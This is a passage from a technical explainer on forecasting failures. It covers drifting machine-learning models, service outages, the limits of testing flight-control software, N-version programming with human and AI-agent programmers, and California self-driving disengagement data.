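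Suppose a laser's current has risen by 6% in 3,000 hours, so μ is 2 percentage points per thousand hours, and suppose σ is 0.5 in the same units. The current can rise another 4 points before the laser counts as failed, so the mean remaining life is 4/2 = 2 thousand hours, with a standard deviation of about 350 hours. The chance that the laser fails within the next 1,500 hours is 5.1% + 0.9% = 6.0%, and there is a 90% chance that it fails between about 1,480 and 2,630 hours from now.

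That range is too narrow, because the engineer estimated μ from the same 3,000 hours. The standard error of μ is σ/√3, or 0.29, and raising or lowering μ by that much changes the mean remaining life to about 1,750 or 2,340 hours. Measuring the current more often would improve the estimate of σ but not that of μ, whose precision depends only on the length of the record.

The straight-line trend is also an assumption, and Clark and colleagues warn that the wrong trend biases the forecast. For cracks in metal, engineers have a physical rule that relates the speed of growth to the stress at the crack, but no comparable rule exists for the accuracy of a prediction model. In one version of the engineers' rule, a crack grows at a rate proportional to its length. Suppose a crack has grown from 1 to 2 millimetres in a year, and the part fails when the crack reaches 8 millimetres. A straight line gives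 the part six more years, but proportional growth gives it two.

### Models that lose accuracy after release

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how prediction models age. They collected 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 US stocks. They applied four standard methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network) to each dataset, which made 128 dataset-method pairs.

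They simulated deployment by training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a later date. They repeated this 20,000 times with random starting dates and random gaps, and calculated the relative error

E(age) = (mean squared error at that age) / (mean squared error just after training).

Accuracy fell as the model aged in 91% of the pairs. That figure includes slight losses as well as severe ones, and it comes from simulations rather than services in use. Vela and colleagues also excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so the models deteriorated even though the data looked stable. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout, so monitoring the data alone would not have shown which of the two was about to fail.

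More recent studies follow medical models over longer periods. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built three models that predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them quarter by quarter on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three drifted on several measures of performance. These models were built only for the study, but *From model failure to system harm* cites a similar change in a model that the department deployed nationally. That model raised more false alarms over time, so a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct.

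How fast a model appears to deteriorate depends on which metric the analyst monitors. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 US health survey and applied unchanged to later surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, the probability that it ranked a person with the condition above a person without it fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79. By 2024 the model was therefore predicting about 27% more cases than occurred.

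We can apply the laser calculation to that ratio, which fell by an average of 0.027 a year. If a health agency decided to replace the model when the ratio reached 0.70, the model would have 3.3 years left. With a limit of 0.75, it would have less than a year and a half. Neither limit has a physical basis, and the estimates assume that the ratio will keep falling at its average rate from a period that included a pandemic.

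### Drift, breaks and spread

A degradation model can forecast gradual drift of this kind if the analyst has a long enough record and a sensible threshold. But gradual changes may not follow a straight line. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle in airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern. An analyst who fitted a straight line to the rising half of that cycle would wrongly predict a failure.

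A degradation model extrapolates from trends in a system's past accuracy, so it cannot predict a sudden break such as the coronavirus pandemic. Davis and colleagues describe a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the pandemic. Its operators temporarily disabled it.

Some changes in operating conditions are known in advance, such as scheduled software updates. *The impact of updated imaging software* compared breast-cancer models on ultrasound images made before and after such an update, and found that some generalised well and others poorly. A hospital can run this kind of test before it installs an update, but the test measures performance under the new conditions rather than extrapolating it from the old ones.

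The combined effect can be irregular, as it was for Davis and colleagues' surgical models. An automatic monitor recalibrated each model when its predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes. It recalibrated the mortality model in 2014 and 2018, then not again through 2023. It recalibrated the readmission model six times, including twice in 2014 and twice in 2020. A steady drift would have led to more evenly spaced recalibrations.

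Vela and colleagues also found models whose typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad cases widened. The Wiener process allows for some widening, because the standard deviation across many units grows as σ√t, but the gap sometimes fluctuated instead of following that formula. An operator worried about the worst cases could track a high percentile of the error instead of the median and forecast when it will reach a limit. Estimating a high percentile takes more data than estimating a median.

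### Late labels and accuracy estimates without them

A laser's current can be measured at any time, but a prediction model's accuracy can be measured only once the correct answers, called labels, are known. For the surgical models, labels take 30 days to arrive. With quarterly testing, if a model broke on 1 January, the first complete set of results to show the failure would be available at the end of April. A forecast of remaining life is useless if the remaining life is shorter than this delay.

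Sometimes the labels never arrive. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software alone reports the X-rays it considers normal, hospitals can no longer run audits that compare different readings of the same image. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often monitor radiology software through informal feedback and occasional audits, and these methods often need labels too.

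Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, a task that *Suitability Filter* (2025) calls unsupervised accuracy estimation. One method is importance weighting. The analyst starts with old cases whose answers are known and gives each a weight

w(x) = (frequency of cases like x now) / (frequency of cases like x in the old data).

The weighted share of correct predictions is the estimate of current accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. Older patients made up 20% of past cases, so its accuracy was 92%. If they make up half of today's patients, each past case gets a weight of 2.5 if the patient was older and 0.625 if younger, and the estimate falls to 87.5%.

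This is correct only if the model is still right for 95% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the usual assumption as an unchanged P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Better surgical care would violate this assumption. In Davis and colleagues' data, readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. If identical patients had become less likely to be readmitted, the model would now overstate their risk, but every weight would still be 1 and the estimated accuracy would not change.

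Another approach assumes that outcomes become more or less common but that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, calls this label shift. Suppose a test for a disease flags 80% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't, and today it flags 24% of everyone. If π is the share of people with the disease, then

0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π),

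so π is 20% and the test's accuracy is 88%. But suppose the disease has changed, and the test now catches only half of the cases. The same 24% would then mean that 35% of people have the disease, and the accuracy would be 76%. The unlabelled data can't distinguish the two situations.

Methods based on a model's confidence scores face the same problem. They use labelled data to estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and they fail if that relation changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no method can predict a loss of accuracy with certainty without labels. If only the correct answers change, the inputs and outputs stay the same, and so does anything calculated from them.

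Assumptions of this kind are easier to defend when someone knows why the data changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when the reason is unknown, a labelled sample from the new conditions must supply the missing information. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists re-read a random sample of the images that the software called normal. If they re-read 300 and found no missed abnormalities, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of all images called normal that contain an abnormality.

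### Forecasting the number of outages

A service can also fail as a whole, which users notice immediately. In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, Yim (2025) analysed seven years of outages at machine-learning services used on billions of devices to forecast the number of outages each month. Older software-reliability models assume a fixed number of defects, which Yim considers unsuitable for services whose frequent updates add new ones.

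Yim tested TimesFM, a neural network already trained on many other time series, including search trends and Wikipedia page views. The simpler alternatives were repeating the previous month's count, averaging several recent months, and fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each month's count from a weighted sum of the preceding counts. Every forecast was for one month ahead. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of the average monthly count over all seven years.

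| Method | Years 2 to 7 | Years 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Moving average | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Previous month | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Autoregressive model | 22.0% | 14.8% |

TimesFM did best over the whole period, mainly because it adapted faster to the large swings of the second and third years. When the counts settled down, a moving average was more accurate. The errors in the table are somewhat optimistic because, for every method that used several past months, they are for the number of months that gave the lowest error on the test data. Training TimesFM further on the outage data made almost no difference.

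Yim also forecast outages by cause. Engineers' reports had assigned about 43% of the last three years' outages to one or more of eight causes, most often experiments on the live service. Yim used an autoregressive model to forecast the seventh year's experiment-related outages from the start of that year. The forecast total was within 6% of the actual total, but the monthly forecasts were off by about 20% on average. A moving average came within 2% of the yearly total and TimesFM within 9%. This was not a clean test, because Yim had chosen the autoregressive model for its accuracy on two years that included the seventh.

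The 6% error also looks too small to expect again. Yim publishes monthly outages as shares of the seven-year total, not as counts. The shares for that year are all close to multiples of one number, which suggests two to six outages a month and 48 in the year. If outages occur independently at a constant rate, a total of 48 would typically vary by about 7, or 14%, by chance alone. Even a forecast based on the exact underlying rate would therefore often miss by more than 6%.

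These methods assume that the pattern of past counts will persist. Yim did not divide the counts by usage, so a lower forecast could reflect either a more reliable service or a less busy one. The forecasts can help a manager judge whether a year's efforts to prevent outages are working, but they don't indicate when the next outage will come.

### Warnings of individual outages

In *Outage-Watch*, Agarwal, Bisht and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to predict individual outages from live measurements. They used three months of data from a cloud service at a large software company. They reduced about 2,000 measurements to 42 and forecast five of them that reflect service quality: workload, processor use, memory use, response time and errors.

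A neural network reads the last 60 minutes of all 42 measurements and predicts a probability distribution for each of the five, ten minutes ahead. The distribution is a mixture of three bell curves, so the chance of exceeding a threshold H is

P(y > H) = Σ αₖ {1 − Φ[(H − μₖ)/σₖ]},

where αₖ is the weight of curve k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation. The system raises an alarm if this probability becomes high enough. As with the laser, it forecasts whether a signal will cross a threshold, but the network learns the signal's behaviour from data instead of assuming a steady drift.

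The training data contained no outages and the test data only one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained the network to recognise lesser disturbances, in which a measurement spent at least half of a ten-minute window above its 95th percentile and at least one alert went off. On this substitute task, *Outage-Watch* scored 0.98, where 1 means finding every disturbance without a false alarm. A neural network that classified disturbances directly scored 0.91, a random forest 0.87, gradient boosting 0.85 and a simple probabilistic classifier 0.59.

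The system performed less well on real outages. The company ran it for two months, during which four outages occurred. The system predicted three of them, and three of its eight alarms were correct. The random forest predicted one outage and raised 11 alarms, while gradient boosting predicted two and raised 12. Agarwal and colleagues counted alarms only from the day before each of the three outages to two days after it, or roughly nine days. If false alarms were as frequent on the other days, the system would have raised nearly 30 more, and about one alarm in twelve would have been correct.

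The warnings were also short. In one case, *Outage-Watch* raised its alarm 33 minutes after a queue got stuck and 67 minutes before the company's existing monitoring declared an outage. In another, the alarm came 3 minutes after a faulty update began causing trouble and 22 minutes before the declaration. Both alarms gave engineers useful time, but they came after the fault had begun, so they are closer to early detection than to forecasting.

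### Failures that bypass the signal

*Outage-Watch* missed the fourth outage because none of the five measurements changed. A change had accidentally triggered a user-interface feature that blocked requests. Agarwal and colleagues report that the system caught 100% of outages, but they exclude this one on the grounds that it could not have been detected from the data. This outage is the most informative of the four for estimating how many outages will arrive without warning. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that only 50% to 70% of incidents show up in the measurements and that the company learns of the others from users.

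Better forecasts of the same measurements can't help predict outages that don't show up in them first. If 60% of outages do show up first and the system catches 90% of those, 46% of all outages still come without warning. The operator has to forecast those from past counts, as Yim did.

The laser avoids this difficulty because its failure is defined as the signal crossing the limit. In most other cases, the signal only accompanies the damage. *On competing risk and degradation processes* models this situation with an observable marker and a separate, hidden degradation process. The unit fails when the hidden process reaches an unknown threshold. An engineer who understands the mechanism can explain why the marker should follow the damage and which failures it will miss.

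When the cause of failure is unknown, an operator has only past failures to show how closely the monitoring data are connected to failure, and a reliable service has few of them. If three of four past outages were detectable in the monitoring data, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of detectable outages runs from 19% to 99%. Even that range assumes that future outages will resemble past ones, and a new software release can introduce a kind of outage that the monitoring data don't show.

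## Flight-control software: what failure-free hours can show

In many modern airliners, a computer reads the pilot's controls and works out how to move the wing and tail surfaces, so a software fault could cause a crash. Yim could forecast the next month's total outages from previous months, which had several each. The makers of flight-control software hope to have no failures at all, yet they must justify a claim about its failure rate before the aircraft carries passengers.

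The best-known target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, apply this rate to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each flies about 3,500 hours a year, the fleet has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They don't find the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's version excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that a figure derived from the risk to the whole aircraft has to cover failures from every cause.

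### Three billion hours

By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour on the failure rate requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system running continuously. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need more than 850 years of passenger service.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

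Computing is much cheaper now, so a company might run 340,000 simulated copies for a year. That would give it evidence only about simulated flights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to produce dangerous combinations about as often as real flights do, including combinations nobody has thought of.

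Testers might also hope to extrapolate a program's reliability from the faults they find and fix. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six successive bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that chance and extended it until the program met the target for a ten-hour flight. According to the line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take another 340,000 years. Testers find the common faults first, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

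Less demanding targets are feasible to test. Establishing a bound of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies could accumulate in about four months. Systems that act rarely can also be tested much faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the ten-hour target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time.

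### How much a clean record predicts

The rule of three bounds the failure rate, but a passenger might prefer to know the chance that the software will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this chance with Bayesian statistics, by updating an observer's prior for the failure rate λ with the test result.

Suppose the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the rate is λ, the probability of that record is e^(−λt₀). An observer who considers every value of λ equally plausible has a flat prior, and the updated distribution of λ, called the posterior, is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

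P(T > t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give the software a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. To have an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. The flat prior also gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, so in this case the Bayesian bound agrees with the rule of three.

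Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, since it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as no less likely than one between 0 and 1. Engineers usually know something about the software and how its developers wrote it. A gamma distribution can represent such knowledge. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) and its mean is a/b, so it resembles the belief of someone who has already seen a failures in b hours. A failure-free test of t₀ hours simply adds t₀ to b, and the chance of surviving a further t hours becomes

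P(T > t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a.

In their example, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. The last two rows of the table show priors that they found would meet this requirement. The first row adds a more sceptical observer, who expects about one failure per 1,000 hours.

| Prior | Chance of surviving a million hours, before the test | After 1,000 failure-free hours |
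|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| a = 0.11, b = 837 | 46% | 50% |
| a = 0.5, b = 332,333 | 49.9% | 50% |

All three observers saw the same test. The two who ended up believing in a million-hour system believed in it almost as strongly beforehand, and the test changed their confidence by at most four percentage points. A strong prior is reasonable if good evidence supports it, but that evidence has to come from something other than the 1,000 hours of testing.

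### Redundant programs

Engineers often build a very reliable machine from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Copies of a program share its faults, so in N-version programming separate teams write different programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on.

With three versions, the system fails when at least two are wrong on the same input. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

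3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

Butler and Finelli take p to be one in a million. The voted system then fails on about 3 in a trillion inputs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times an hour at one input a second. Almost all of this claimed reliability comes from assuming that the three versions fail independently. If they always failed together, the rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻³ failures an hour, over 300,000 times higher.

Testing can't establish that the versions fail independently at the level required. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, independence implies about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joint failures an hour. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁵. A year-long test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent when the joint failure rate was more than 300 times higher than they thought. To rule this out, they would have to measure the joint failure rate directly,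 which takes as long as testing the whole system.

The independence assumption can be tested at lower reliability, and Knight and Leveson reported such a test in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

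Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, two or more programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

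The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, some students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such failures coincide, even when the programmers work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

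Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. A more recent experiment supports their caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

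Voting still helped, because two programs can overrule a very bad third one. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, and the average trio failed 131 times. But voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times if the programs had failed independently.

### Evidence from outside the test

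US telephone switches, which contain complex software, reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini don't dispute that such reliable software can be built, but they argue that nobody could have known how reliable the switches were until they had run for a very long time. If direct testing can't provide enough evidence, a developer needs other grounds for a strong prior.

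One candidate is the development process. Suppose a company has used the same methods for n earlier products, and all of them achieved the required reliability. Starting from ignorance about the methods' success rate, the probability that the next product will also succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If all ten earlier products met their reliability target, the estimate still leaves an 8% chance that the new one falls short. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. It also assumes we know that the ten earlier products met the target, which would take billions of hours to establish for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

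Aviation regulators relied on evidence about how software was developed. The guidelines for certifying airliner software described good practice but set no numerical limit on software errors, because the committee that wrote them had found no method of estimating error rates that it could trust. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, even though, according to *Design for Validation*, their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software.

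A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it may contain mistakes, and finding a mistake doesn't show how often the program fails. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description omits a situation that occurs in flight, the program can still do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

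Simplicity can make proof more useful. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains an argument for systems with two channels. Channel A does the full job and is too complex to be free of faults. Channel B does only what safety requires, and is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For the system to fail on a given demand, A must fail on it and B must contain a fault. Whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so it can't depend on which demands defeat A, and

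P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

If channel A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is one chance in 1,000 that channel B has a fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁷. Testing can support the first number and proof or careful analysis the second, and neither number is extremely small. The assessor doesn't have to show that the two channels fail independently. But the assessor is unsure of both numbers, and multiplying best guesses gives too low a bound if the same misunderstanding of the requirements could have made both channels worse.

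A more cautious option is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a claim that software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that ruled out any claim that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate mechanisms. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support a claim at that limit.

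### The worst prior consistent with what the assessor knows

A gamma prior requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is. Few could defend so much detail, and when there are no failures, the details largely determine the answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the final claim.

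Take an assessor who wants 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours, so the claimed bound p is 10⁻⁴. From analysis of the design, the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than the goal ε = 10⁻⁶. Call this prior confidence θ. For a failure-free test, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. A good system is then no better than the assessor has claimed, and a bad one is only just bad enough to break the claim, so it has the best possible chance of passing the test. After n failure-free hours, the confidence in the claim is

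θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε) = 0.747 / 0.000099 ≈ 7,500 hours.

The rule of three requires 30,000 failure-free hours. With only 10% prior confidence, the formula that takes prior confidence into account requires 52,000, so a method that uses prior knowledge can require more testing than one that ignores it. No amount of testing would support a bound below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than the goal.

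A single failure greatly increases the number of hours needed. The assessor must now also state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, perhaps 10⁻⁸ because of hardware faults. The worst prior then puts the 90% at that rate, where a failure would be extremely unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is bad. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 100,000 hours in total, compared with about 47,000 in the conventional calculation with one failure.

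The method doesn't make the aviation target practical to test either. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the software meets a goal of 10⁻¹¹, the test must last 755 million hours, or 86,000 years, which is about a quarter of the time needed without that prior confidence. An assessor who could test for only 100,000 hours would need to be almost exactly 95% confident before starting, which agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion.

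Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Showing that the cars are as safe as human drivers would take 275 million fatality-free miles, but only 69 million if there is already 90% confidence that their fatality rate is 100 times lower than human drivers'. They suggest that this confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify without analysing the machine-learning software. The result therefore depends on an argument about the system's architecture, much like the one for two channels.

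Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows one test's failure to change the chance that the next test fails. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews methods that carry over evidence from before a software update, if the assessor can argue that the update was an improvement. It also describes a staged release in which a small fleet operates first, and its failure-free record justifies a limited period of further operation, which then adds to the record. This approach suits failure-free records because they support forecasts for a period comparable to the one already observed much better than forecasts for one a thousand times longer.

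Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers, machine-learning components that sort inputs into categories. Their example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and allows each one or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, it makes each error twice. An analyst who knows only that there were four failures, and not their types, can't tell whether the monitor allowed four dangerous movements or none. Salako and Muhammad find that even analysts who try to use such coarse records cautiously can become far too confident in the software.

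Better records are hard to obtain because an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. The method also treats decisions as independent, which Salako and Muhammad regard as an approximation at best. If the monitor runs ten times a second, 50,000 decisions cover less than an hour and a half of driving, and hundreds of them may concern the same car in the next lane.

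## Self-driving test cars in California: repeated failures and software fixes

A self-driving test car can fail many times on public roads because a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over, whereas flight-control software has to be reliable before it carries passengers. After a failure, engineers change the software and send the car out again. The resulting record of hundreds of failures is enough to estimate a failure rate and sometimes to see whether it is falling. Forecasting the rate is harder because the software keeps changing.

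### What a disengagement measures

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has run a permit programme for self-driving test cars since 2014. Until the DMV changed its rules in 2026, companies had to report each car's monthly mileage and every disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode. Drivers sometimes took over because the car warned them to, and sometimes because they decided it was unsafe to go on.

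From December 2017, the reports gave the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used these dates to study how often disengagements recurred in the same cars at four companies that tested extensively over the next two years.

| Company | Cars | Thousands of miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles |
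|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 |

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failures because a cautious driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation. Pan and colleagues point out that the count also misses cases where the car does something hazardous and the driver doesn't take over.

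Because the reports are public, companies have a reason to keep their rates low, which they can do without improving the software. Suppose that in 100,000 miles, a fleet's drivers take over 10 times when the car is about to do something dangerous and 20 times when they don't need to. If the company trains them to wait longer, and the unnecessary takeovers fall to 5, its reported rate halves, from 30 takeovers to 15. A company can also test on easier roads. Cruise tested in San Francisco and Zoox in the city's downtown, so Zoox's high rate may be partly due to harder streets.

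Disengagements carry some information about safety. In the 2025 JMP talk *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a statistician found that Waymo tended to have more collisions per mile in months when it had more disengagements per mile, though the relationship was modest.

Hong, Lian and colleagues proposed SMART, a framework for AI reliability. The letters stand for the system's structure, metrics (what to count), analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. For a test car, an analyst would map the modules and their connections, choose a metric such as disengagements per mile, and study the causes that companies report. The analyst would then model how the failures recur and plan tests that provoke the rare, severe ones sooner.

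### Models of failure and repair

For a system that keeps running after a failure, engineers replace the hazard rate with an intensity, λ(t), which is the expected number of failures per unit of time at time t. The expected total up to time t is

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds.

In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the intensity may change over time. The number of failures between times s and t follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(t) − Λ(s), regardless of how many failures came before. Reliability growth means that the intensity falls as engineers find and fix faults.

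Two classic software models make different assumptions about the faults that remain. In the Goel–Okumoto model,

Λ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), so that λ(t) = b[a − Λ(t)].

The expected number of faults in the program at the start is *a*, and each fault has the same chance, *b* per unit of time, of causing a failure. Engineers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure and never add a new one. Every fix therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and eventually no faults remain.

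The Musa–Okumoto model has

Λ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt), so that λ(t) = λ₀e^(−θΛ(t)).

Here λ₀ is the starting rate, and each expected failure lowers the rate by the same proportion. The first fixes lower the rate most, which fits programs like Butler and Finelli's, where testers found the common faults first. The rate keeps falling, but the expected number of failures has no upper limit.

Suppose a program fails 10 times a month at first and 5 times a month after a year. Goel–Okumoto implies 87 failures in that first year and Musa–Okumoto 83, a difference far too small to detect. Over the next four years, Goel–Okumoto predicts 81 failures and Musa–Okumoto 132. An analyst who doesn't know how the remaining faults are distributed has little basis for choosing between these forecasts. Neither model allows for a release that makes the program worse.

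### Trends at four companies

Hong and colleagues adjusted the intensity for mileage:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance that car i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is now the company's baseline rate per thousand miles on that day. When the baseline is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles a day is expected to have 0.005 disengagements a day. The companies reported mileage by month, so the researchers spread it evenly over the days of each month.

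In the classic growth models, the rate falls because testing exposes faults. With this adjustment, t is the calendar date, so the fitted rate per mile falls at the same pace whether the cars drive a thousand miles or a million. The curve therefore describes a trend and can no longer be used to estimate how many faults remain.

They tried three formulas for the baseline. One was Musa–Okumoto. Another was a Weibull curve,

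Λ₀(t) = θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)],

which becomes Goel–Okumoto when θ₃ is 1. The last was the Gompertz curve,

Λ₀(t) = θ₁[θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃],

where θ₂ and θ₃ lie between 0 and 1. With a Gompertz curve, the rate can rise for a while before it falls. They also fitted a spline, which adds together several smooth, rising curves and can follow almost any pattern in the data. A spline needs no assumption about the remaining faults, but for the same reason it gives no guide to what happens after the data end.

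Hong and colleagues compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter, with lower values being better. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve scored 2,769.7 and Musa–Okumoto 2,769.8, a difference too small to favour either. They describe Waymo's rate as falling from near 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.05, but their Gompertz parameters imply that it rose from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then fell to 0.056.

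Cruise improved more clearly. Its fitted rate fell from 0.23 to just under 0.05.

Pony AI's disengagement rate appeared to fall from about 10 per thousand miles to 0.1, but the high starting rate came from a few events over very few miles. During the first 200 days, all the company's disengagements came from two cars that each drove only about 10 miles a day. None of the three formulas matched its counts well.

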